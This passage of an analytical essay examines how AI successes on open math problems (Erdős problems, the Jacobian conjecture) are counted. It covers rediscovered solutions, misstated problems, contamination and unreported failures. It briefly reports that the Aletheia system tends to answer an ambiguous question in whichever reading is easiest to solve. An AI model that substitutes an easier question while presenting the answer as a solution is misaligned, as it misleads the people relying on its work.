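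An article from the Mathematical Association of America offers an explanation that preserves part of the neglect argument. According to the article, the model used ideas that mathematicians had already explored and written about. Its contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until one gave a counterexample. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they had presumably spent less effort on disproving it. On this view, mathematicians had neglected the possibility that the conjecture was false, though the problem itself had received plenty of attention. I also give some weight to the opposite view, because the proof uses algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the question before. More effort to disprove the conjecture might therefore still have failed.

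Problems 146 and 183 were among ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. Problem 146 concerns ex(n, H), the largest number of edges in a graph on n points that contains no copy of a given graph H. Erdős and Simonovits conjectured in 1984 that ex(n, H) is at most a constant times n^(2 − 1/r) if the points of H split into two groups with edges only between the groups, and every part of H has a point with at most r neighbours in that part.

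*Problem #146*, a copy of the Erdős site's entry from January 2026, lists the conjecture as open even for r = 2. In that case the conjectured upper bound on ex(n, H) is n^1.5, and Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov proved a bound of n^1.875 in 2003. MathWorld's *Erdős Degeneracy Conjecture* describes OpenAI's counterexample, a fixed H with r = 2 for which ex(n, H) grows at least as fast as n^(1.5 + ε) for some ε > 0.

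Problem 183 concerns R(3; k), the smallest number of points for which every colouring of the edges between them with k colours contains a triangle whose edges are all the same colour. Mathematicians had worked for decades on both small cases and the general question. For four colours, *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles* gives a lower bound of 51 from the 1970s and an upper bound of 64 from 1995. Erdős offered $100 for a proof that R(3; k)^(1/k) has a finite limit. OpenAI's new lower bound grows faster than any exponential in k, so the limit is infinite.

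In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that an internal version of its Astra model produced the arguments, that people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and that the model then formalized each argument in Lean. It puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. In the link-blog post *1st August 2026*, the programmer Willison (2026) takes this to mean $2,000 per problem and points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that on without success. Willison also quotes a description of the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". That description fits both problems that specialists keep failing to solve and problems that they have abandoned.

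The Jacobian conjecture, which is not an Erdős problem, concerns polynomial maps F from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how F stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is a non-zero constant, F can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture is that F can then be reversed everywhere by another polynomial map. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the conjecture to 1939 and its refutation to 19 July 2026. Arno van den Essen wrote a book about the conjecture in 2000.

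Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced the counterexample and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. They verified the map independently in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The whole counterexample fits on a few lines:

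F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anybody can check this in a few minutes, but finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao compares the number of conditions such a map must meet with the number of coefficients that can be adjusted to meet them. A determinant of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish. A generic polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, or 360 for the three components together. He concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

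A geometric explanation appeared within days. Tao's version multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. As long as the linear and quadratic polynomials have no common root, a small change in the cubic determines the change in each, so the map from pairs to cubics is locally reversible. The remaining step, which Tao calls a miracle, is that a suitable three-dimensional slice of the space of such pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Van den Essen (2026) gives his own derivation in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

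Experts consider the result a milestone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. People found the simple explanations only after they had seen the answer, so the existence of those explanations doesn't show that the problem was easy.

In all four cases the AI result went against the conjecture or, for #183, against the outcome for which Erdős had offered money. Four cases remembered because they succeeded can't establish a pattern, and AI systems may simply be better at finding counterexamples than proofs. In Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra disproved two conjectures and proved three. Still, specialists may have neglected one direction or method on a problem they studied intensively. Problem 1196, from 1966, may be a smaller example. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved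 a 60-year-old math problem* reports that leading mathematicians had tried and failed, and that Price's solution came from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Castelvecchi cites commenters who said that earlier attempts began by rephrasing the question in terms of probability, which GPT's proof did not do.

More exceptions have since appeared. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. The page counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. GPT-6 Astra's solutions include #1, a problem from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Neglect is a poor explanation for most of these solutions, given how Bloom chose the list. But there is still a selection effect within the 68, since the 17 solved first are probably easier for current systems than the other 51.

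### Measuring neglect before an attempt

Data could show whether AI systems mostly solve neglected problems, if somebody recorded how much attention each problem had received before a system tried it. No single measure of attention is good enough.

| Sign of attention | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with partial results | Failed attempts seldom become papers, least of all failed searches for a counterexample | Two questions from problem 12 had several papers, yet a small change to an old construction would have answered both |
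| Citations | Erdős often posed many problems in one paper, so a citation doesn't show which one interested the reader | A survey that cites the paper for one question raises the total for all of them |
| Prize money | It reflects Erdős's own opinion at one time, and many important problems have no prize | Problem 183 carried $100, and Bloom's 68 leave out some problems with large prizes |
| Comments and reactions on the site | The comment function dates only from August 2025, and AI users also leave comments | Most problems attracted only sporadic comments |
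| Years since the last progress | Abandoned problems and heavily studied ones can have the same value | OpenAI's ten results, with no progress for a decade |

The site also lets users mark a problem as difficult or tractable, or say that they are working on it. In February 2026, Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #165* showed "None" in all of these fields. That problem concerns the Ramsey numbers R(3, k), which combinatorialists have studied for decades, so an empty field is weak evidence of neglect.

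Papers with partial results are probably the best single sign that somebody made a serious attempt at a problem. A record should include whether each paper worked towards a proof or a disproof, because #90 had plenty of papers that worked towards a proof. The record also needs a date, because new papers, citations and comments quickly follow an AI solution. Comparing solved problems with unsolved ones on these measures would also require the full list of attempted problems.

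Measures of neglect may also become harder to interpret. Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them. If other specialists do the same, a problem may lack recent papers only because they expect an AI system to solve it.

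## Old solutions and misstated problems that enter the count

A correct AI answer can raise the count without settling an open problem. Someone may have published a solution decades ago while the database still listed the problem as open. Or the listed statement may differ from the question Erdős meant to ask, often in a way that makes the problem much easier.

The best data on how often old solutions and misstated problems enter the count come from Google DeepMind's batch run over the Erdős problems in December 2025. Feng and colleagues had mathematicians grade the answers and, on Tao's advice, emphasised the failures when they published the results.

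### From 700 problems to 13

The system in this run was Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a form of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel. Aletheia writes ordinary mathematical prose and doesn't use Lean. According to a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), one part of the agent generates a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises the solution, until the checking part approves it or the agent reaches a preset limit. Aletheia can also search the web.

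From 2 to 9 December, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. It returned 212 answers that its verifier marked as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them working outside their own fields, quickly screened these and had narrowed them to 27 candidates by about 21 December. Specialists then checked those carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

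Twelve of the 212 answers were impossible to grade clearly, for instance because the question was open-ended. The other 200 break down as follows:

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% | |
| Aletheia offered an answer | 212 | 30.3% | |
| Mathematicians could grade the answer | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Wrong | 137 | 19.6% | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
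| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Thirteen out of 200 is 6.5%, the relevant rate for deciding whether to read one of Aletheia's answers. Out of all 700 problems, the same 13 answers come to 1.9%. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions and Aletheia solved only part of two others, so its success rate for complete new solutions is 2 out of 700, or 0.3%.

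Jiang and colleagues object to treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the literature, and the 700 were counted as open because the database listed them that way, without anyone checking each one. Removing the nine problems with known solutions from both numbers gives 4 out of 691, or 0.6%, but nobody knows how many of the other 687 also have forgotten solutions.

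At least 137 (65%) of the 212 answers that the automatic verifier accepted were wrong. The team didn't have time to read Aletheia's output on the other 488 problems, so any correct solution that the verifier rejected is missing from the count of 13.

### Nine new solutions, then five, then four

At one stage the team believed it had nine new solutions. By the time the paper came out in January 2026 the number was five, and in the revised version of 5 February it is four. Every reduction came from the discovery of earlier work, not from a mathematical error.

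| Category | First published version | Version of 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete new solution | 652, 1051 | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 654, 935, 1040 | 654, 1040 |
| Rediscovery of an existing solution | 397, 659, 1089 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Solution found in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |
| New, at least in part | 5 | 4 |

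Problem 935 accounts for the last change. It concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. Aletheia answered one of its three questions. After publication, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that this question was almost identical to one in problem 367, and that he had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025. The companion paper gives the corrected total of four. Jiang and colleagues' survey, released months later, still gives the older split of five new solutions and eight old ones.

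In the companion paper, Feng and colleagues rate three of the four remaining solutions as having negligible novelty and the fourth, to #1051, as having minor novelty. Problem 652 follows immediately from a 1998 theorem by Pach and Sharir, which Aletheia quoted with the wrong exponents. For #654, Aletheia found a simple counterexample using points on two perpendicular lines. Erdős had elsewhere asked a version that also forbids three points on a line, and Aletheia answered that version incorrectly. For #1040, Aletheia answered the first of two questions correctly and the second incorrectly.

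Problem 1051 is to determine whether certain infinite sums of fractions must be irrational. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer, and one rejected it because it called an important step "standard" without proving it. The graders never agreed, so the team published the answer from a later run instead. By the strictest grader's standard, the original run produced one complete new solution out of 700.

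### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions (79%) answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A few of the problem statements contained copying errors or errors from Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings, and the team hadn't given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different ways of combining functions. Feng and colleagues also observe in the companion paper that the system tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would see that this reading was unintended.

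A batch run makes this worse because it selects for easy statements, and faulty statements are often easy. Suppose that 60 of the 700 statements had an easy unintended reading, and that the system found a correct answer to 80% of those but to only 2% of the other 640. It would produce 48 correct answers to unintended questions and about 13 to intended ones. These probabilities are made up to resemble the real run, but they show how faults in fewer than 9% of the statements can account for nearly four fifths of the correct answers.

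Many of the 50 answers were trivial, which at least warns the reader, but Problem 75 gave no such warning. It asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) if joined points must have different colours. For every ε > 0, any sufficiently large finite set of n points in the graph must also contain more than n^(1 − ε) points with no edges between them.

Aletheia used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. By this theorem, for any function f, there is a graph needing ℵ₁ colours in which a finite piece can need k colours only if it has at least f(k − 3) points. If f grows fast enough, a piece with n points needs at most about log log n colours, so some colour covers at least about n / log log n points. No edge joins two points of the same colour, so these are the points the problem asks for.

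Aletheia's proof was correct and the problem wasn't trivial, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had intended a different question. Feng and colleagues note that a stronger version of the question was missing the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. Bloom's site had accurately copied the statement from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself got it wrong. Aletheia also solved the stronger version as listed, but besides the misstatement, a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, which Aletheia didn't cite, already contained essentially the same result.

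Collections other than Bloom's have these faults too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) removed a group theory question from its set of open research problems because the answer was already in the literature. It also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic. This version says that a complete theory has either at most countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers. It follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which says that no size lies strictly between those two.

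### Solutions that already existed

When an AI system produces an old solution, it may have looked the solution up, remembered it from training or worked it out again. Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had opened the earlier source. If they found none, they classed the result as a rediscovery. But the logs can't show whether Aletheia remembered the solution or worked it out again. *Contamination* means that a solution, or most of one, was already in the system's training data. Contamination is possible even when the system never searched for anything.

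The answer to **Problem 333** was already in the literature. The problem asks whether every set of whole numbers with density zero is contained in the pairwise sums of some very thin set, with far fewer than √N members up to N. Aletheia found that the answer followed from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman, published three years before Erdős and Graham listed the question in a book. Then, on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto posted a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Quanta Magazine reports that another user pointed out the 1977 paper within hours, and that Barreto said he had now fallen for this twice. The correction came quickly because the DeepMind team already knew about the paper from its own unpublished run.

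Problem 1089 is harder to classify. It asks how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee at least n different distances, and whether that number divided by d^(n − 1) approaches a limit as d grows. The limit is 1/(n − 1)! for n ≥ 2. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already settled this in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia never opened that paper, but the sequel, by the Bannais and Dennis Stanton, appears many times in its log. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism, their term for repeating something learned in training without giving credit.

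**Problem 397** is about central binomial coefficients, the middle numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on in the even rows of Pascal's triangle. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether only finitely many products of different ones are equal. Aletheia found infinitely many. If C(m) is the m-th such number, then for every k from 3 upwards

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

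For k = 3, the family gives 20 × 70 × C(50) = 6 × 924 × C(49), which is true because C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, later found the same family. Then somebody noticed that the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team had included a nearly identical question, which one commenter on a problem-solving forum had called "too easy".

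Olympiad problems are common training material, so both systems may have seen the trick before. They may equally have converged on it because it is the natural one to try, and the evidence doesn't settle which happened. There is better evidence that Aletheia found the argument for #935 independently, because van Doorn's comment was posted after the model's training cutoff and the log shows that Aletheia hadn't opened the page. Feng and colleagues put that argument at the level of a graduate exercise, so it isn't surprising that a person and a system found it separately.

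Researchers can mistake an old result for a new one even when they know the field. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had been curious for years about a question on error-correcting codes. After several wrong attempts, GPT-5 gave them an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When they asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro the question, it named Alon's paper.

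A rediscovery adds nothing to a count of newly solved problems. In a count meant to measure what a system can do, though, an uncontaminated rediscovery is worth about as much as a new solution, because the system had to do the same work. Counting its four rediscoveries and four new results, Aletheia worked out at most 8 of 700 problems (1.1%) wholly or partly by itself.

A later experiment somewhat supports treating literature finds separately. The DeepMind team gave the 13 problems to the plain Deep Think system, with the same underlying model as Aletheia and about twice the computation. It solved 8 of them, including all four rediscoveries and three of the four new results, but only one of the five that Aletheia had found in the literature. Aletheia's training in using search tools may explain the difference, though 13 problems are too few to be sure.

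### GPT-5 and the ten solved problems

The ten old solutions that OpenAI announced in October 2025 were to problems 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 903, 1043 and 1079 and the second part of 883. Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it and told it to look online for a solution despite the "open" label. They didn't ask it for a new proof. They ran many of these queries automatically and used GPT-5 again to filter the responses. It didn't invent any references, but it sometimes overstated partial results.

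Ordinary searches had understandably missed these solutions. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. The solution to Problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper solved Problem 1043, and most of the work behind the comment was in an earlier paper in German.

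GPT-5 also found notable partial progress on ten more problems and a misprint in the statement of #1041. On #848 it contributed a new idea that, together with suggestions from people on the site, settled the problem.

These finds made up a large share of the early growth in solved Erdős problems, but the records allow only rough estimates. If all ten of GPT-5's finds were recorded in October 2025, they were 36% of the 28 status changes that Willems lists for that month. Feng and colleagues list all ten problems that language models had newly solved on their own by early February 2026, eight completely and two partially. Adding GPT-5's ten finds and Aletheia's nine old solutions gives 29 problems, about two thirds of which already had solutions.

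That fraction is probably too low for literature search, because other people were searching too, and #281, one of the eight problems with "new" solutions, also has a different, older solution in the literature. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out problems that people and AI systems solved together. A precise figure would require the reason for every status change, which the monthly totals don't include.

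### What formal proof can't check

Checking a proof in Lean wouldn't reveal that a solution is old or a problem is misstated, because the kernel checks the proof only against the statement in the file. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle's solution to #397, for example, was correct but not new. Searching Lean's library for an earlier proof wouldn't help much, because only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, and even a complete formal library might state an old theorem in a form that doesn't resemble the new question.

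Lean helps a little with misstated problems. A formal statement has one exact meaning and is usually short, so an expert can compare it with Erdős's paper without reading the proof, though somebody still has to know what Erdős meant. When a proof of #728 appeared in January 2026, the wording on the site was vague and, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the intended reading was unclear. A user with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found nothing, so the solution counts as new. Barreto, who helped to produce the proof, stresses that it closely follows earlier human arguments.

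Feng and colleagues spent longer searching the literature for existing solutions than checking whether the proofs were correct. A specialist can finish checking a proof line by line, but a literature search has no definite end point.

### Why the count falls after an announcement

Many more people see a solution once it is published, and one of them may remember the old paper. Van Doorn recognised his own construction in the proof of #935, which nobody on the DeepMind team could have done. A proof also makes searching easier, since people can see which theorems and techniques to look for. Besides #333 and #397, Feng and colleagues mention #281 and #1026 as cases where an earlier solution surfaced after someone announced a new one.

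They say human mathematicians seldom duplicate each other's results like this. Their explanation is that many of the AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people had already discovered all the remaining solutions too, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, and never bothered to publish them.

Later information nearly always lowers the number of new solutions. A literature search can find an earlier proof of a result that was counted as new, but a result counted as old becomes new only if the earlier proof turns out to be wrong or to answer a different question. Later information can either raise or lower the credit an AI gets for autonomy. For #728, some people thought the AI's second output had relied on a human's observation until Tao vouched that it hadn't.

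Recent solutions have had less time to be corrected, which can distort trends. Suppose AI systems are credited with ten new solutions every month, but five of each ten were already known, and people discover one of those five in each of the following five months. A list of totals by month of announcement, from oldest to newest, would then read 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. The monthly count appears to double even though nothing about the systems has changed. Comparing each month's total at the same age, for example six months after the announcement, removes this effect.

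### The value of finding lost solutions

Literature finds are useful, not just errors in the count. GPT-5 helped mathematicians who want to use the answer to #1043 by finding it, translating the German paper and explaining the proof. Specialists can also stop working on problems that were settled in 1961. The 50 misread problems were useful too, because the DeepMind team planned to propose clearer wording for them.

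Finding old solutions also helps later counts, because it removes problems that a system might otherwise get credit for "solving". After the October announcement, Bloom, Tao and others also began posting failed searches, in which GPT-5 or another model had looked for an existing solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the answer probably isn't in the published literature. The report is weaker evidence for a result like Sheffer and Lund's on #659, which appeared in a 2014 blog post and covered all but one of the cases needed.

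## Unreported failures

Few people report a failed proof attempt as readily as Bloom and Tao reported their failed literature searches. Someone who gives a chatbot an open problem and gets nothing useful back will usually tell nobody. Tao (2026) wrote in a 17 January post on the social network Mathstodon that a user or company whose tool makes no real progress on a problem has little incentive to say so, and that a negative report is less likely to spread on social media than a solution. He called this one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed.

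Failures also take more work to report. A solution is one document, which Lean or a specialist can check. A failed attempt often ends in a plausible proof, and someone has to find the error before calling it a failure. The mathematicians who graded Aletheia's answers did this 137 times. Companies also have less reason to report failures, because only solutions advertise their models. Tao (2026) adds in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that people who announce successes frequently leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computation used and the degree of contamination.

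### The success rate that readers imagine

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p, and people publish a success with probability r and a failure with probability f. The odds of success among the published attempts are then

published odds = p/(1 − p) × r/f

If a system solves 2% of the problems it attempts, and half of its successes but only 1% of its failures become public, successes make up about 51% of the public attempts. Anyone who takes those attempts as typical will think the system solves about half the problems it attempts, which is about 25 times the true rate.

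The published share also depends more on people's publishing habits than on how well the system performs. If p doubled to 4%, the share would rise only from 51% to 68%. If p stayed at 2% but people began to publish five failures in a hundred, the share would fall to 17%.

With counts, the same problem takes a different form. In this invented example, somebody makes one attempt at each problem and announces every solution:

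| Period | Attempts | Announced solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Second | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

If a system makes six times as many attempts and its success rate halves, the number of announced solutions triples. Someone who follows only the announcements would conclude that the system had improved a great deal.

The lower success rate doesn't prove that the system got worse, either. Suppose 500 of the later attempts were on problems like those in the first period and produced 15 solutions, while the other 2,500 were on harder problems and also produced 15. The success rate on comparable problems would have risen from 2% to 3%, and the overall rate would have fallen only because most of the later problems were harder. So even a complete record of attempts can mislead if it doesn't identify the problems. The first period's 2% is also uncertain because it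 is based on only ten successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%.

### A database that includes failures

In his January post, Tao praised a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, documents language models' attempts at Erdős problems from Bloom's site and Tao's companion list, and at open questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the attempts. Anyone can submit more attempts, but only from the strongest models of the time, such as Gemini Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5.

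On this site, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Community reviewers can then attach one of nine labels, including "incorrect", "partial", "accepted" for a verified solution, "known" for an existing result, and "technicality" for an answer that fits the wording but not the intended problem. These labels would have distinguished most of the outcomes in Aletheia's run.

Many people have quoted a success rate of 1–2% from this project, but its description doesn't define one. The number comes from Tao's summary of the record, "only on the level of a percentage point or two", and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* repeated it as the rate that the database shows. Tao presumably meant genuine solutions divided by problems attempted. This rate depends on how unreviewed claims are counted. If they count as failures, the rate can rise later just because reviewers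 have confirmed some of them.

The 1–2% figure makes much more sense as the share of problems that the models could solve at all, like Tao's other January estimate, than as the chance of solving each problem. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao said that AI tools succeed perhaps 1% or 2% of the time on "any given problem". But he also said that he knew of three separate attempts to run frontier models on every Erdős problem, and that none had produced another purely AI-made solution after the first burst. If each of the roughly 600 problems then open had a 1% chance per attempt, the three attempts would have produced about 18 solutions on average, and the chance of none would have been about one in 70 million. Smaller budgets could explain part of the gap, but the models had probably already solved most of the problems simple enough for the tools of the day and had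 almost no chance with the rest.

This agrees with Tao's remark in the post that the successes were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum". It also means that a mathematician who brought a hard problem to one of these models had a chance well below 1% of getting a solution. Tao didn't tell Patel who ran the three sweeps or which models they used. At one attempt per problem, the sweeps produced some 1,800 failures that a count of solutions leaves out.

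The 1–2% describes the models of January 2026 and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### A census of AI-assisted papers

Research papers are a more careful record than social media, but an author needs a result before writing one. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, by Jiashun Jin, Zheng Tracy Ke and Bingcheng Sui, covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Jin, Ke and Sui had GPT-5.6 Terra read each paper and fill in a questionnaire, quoting the passage that supported each answer about AI use. They found that 3,575 papers disclosed using AI. Of these, 1,712 used it substantively, meaning that AI helped with the mathematics, for example by constructing or formalizing a proof, rather than only with language, code or references.

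Those 1,712 papers contain 717 records of named open problems:

| Outcome, according to the papers' authors | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved | 329 |
| Disproved | 181 |
| Partly resolved | 93 |
| Still open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The first two rows add up to 510, or 71% of the records. Jin, Ke and Sui don't call this a success rate, and it isn't one, mainly because people whose AI system got nowhere rarely have anything to write up. The true rate depends on the share of failures that were written up, which can't be determined from the census. By the formula for published odds, a true success rate of 2.4% would produce the 71% if people wrote up every success and one failure in a hundred. If they wrote up one failure in ten, the true rate would be 20%.

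The 510 isn't a count of solved problems either. The language model took the outcomes from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the proofs or searched for earlier solutions. The sum-product conjecture of 1976 accounts for two of the fifty oldest resolved records, because two papers disprove a form of it. Another of the fifty is Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a textbook result known for decades. Like the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, it presumably entered the list because somebody used AI to formalize it.

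Both AI use and open-problem records are concentrated in a few fields. Combinatorics produced 10% of all papers but 23% of those with substantive AI use, and it has by far the most records of open problems, followed by number theory, algebraic geometry and probability. Substantive AI use appeared in 13% of metric geometry papers and 12% of combinatorics papers, but in only about 2% of papers in numerical analysis and in partial differential equations. Fourteen of the fifty oldest resolved problems are Erdős problems. AI systems may be better at combinatorics, or combinatorialists may try them more often or disclose their use more readily. Jin, Ke and Sui say their data can't separate these explanations.

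The number of papers with substantive AI use rose from 73 in March to 632 in the first 20 days of August. The rise is too large to be chance. Stronger models came out during those months, but presumably more mathematicians were using them too. Dividing resolved problems by papers wouldn't correct for the growth in users, because the number of papers itself depends on how often attempts succeeded.

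The census misses AI use that authors kept quiet about, so a change in how honestly authors report it could look like a change in use. The language model that filled in the questionnaires also made some errors, and volunteers had not finished checking a sample by hand when the paper came out.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its attempts

When other people choose the problems, a company can't easily hide its failures. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test that mathematicians had written for AI systems. DeepMind published Aletheia's failures on a list that it hadn't written either. OpenAI has disclosed less about the open problems on which it evaluates its own models:

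| Announcement in 2026 | Results | Problems tried | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, unit distance conjecture | 1 | A collection of Erdős problems of unstated size | Success rate on this one problem at several levels of computation |
| 1 August | 10 | Not stated | About $2,000 of tokens for finding the solutions |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 families | About 4,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for the average result |

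Better models must account for some of the apparent rapid growth in the results column, since the October results include several famous problems. But nobody can say how much without knowing how many problems were tried in May and August.

In May, OpenAI measured its models' success rate on the unit distance problem only after verifying the first proof. The measurement is useful for that problem, but OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the rate probably overstates how often the same models would solve other problems from the collection.

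In August, OpenAI described the ten results as "a selection" and said that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development. The ten therefore came from a larger number of trials. OpenAI's wording suggests that the $2,000 is the total for all ten, or about $200 each, though Willison read it as the price per problem. Either way, the figure excludes the cost of the failed attempts.

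There is also reason to doubt the claim that these problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts who studied the manuscripts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. The proofs can still be correct and new. But if recent papers had made progress toward the solutions, those two problems were easier in August 2026 than their age suggests, and anyone choosing the ten problems by age would overestimate the model.

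The October release was an improvement because it gave the approximate number of problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that the company judged significant enough to publish. A correct solution that OpenAI considered minor would be missing from the catalogue, just like a failure, so more of the 4,000 problems may have been solved than the catalogue lists. The number could also be lower, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen within about a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

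OpenAI did not publish the prompts or how much computation it used for each problem, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended disclosing prompts and compute costs. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This describes the run that succeeded, and it would still be true if nine earlier runs on the same problem had failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

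The average of three hours is also a poor guide to the resources that hard problems require. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, but a few, including the one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars in computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

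Nearly two months after the release, OpenAI still had not published a list of the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Sutherland's view that it should, because that is how open science works. By the company's own account, these problems number in the thousands. With the full list, other people could run other models on the same problems, and OpenAI could test its next model on them under the same conditions. Publishing totals by field and by source of the problems could at least partly address any concern OpenAI might have about showing rivals where its model is weak.

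The figure of 4,000 may include problems that the model posed itself. The same article reports that several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, part of the list resembles the output of AutoMath, Kalfus's program that looks for open problems it might be able to solve. A success rate on such a list would partly measure how well the model picks questions, and some of the "open problems" would be questions that no human had asked.

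### One solved problem as proof of ability

Someone impressed by these results can fairly object that counting failures misses the main point, because a correct solution to a hard open problem shows that AI can solve such problems, regardless of how many attempts were made.

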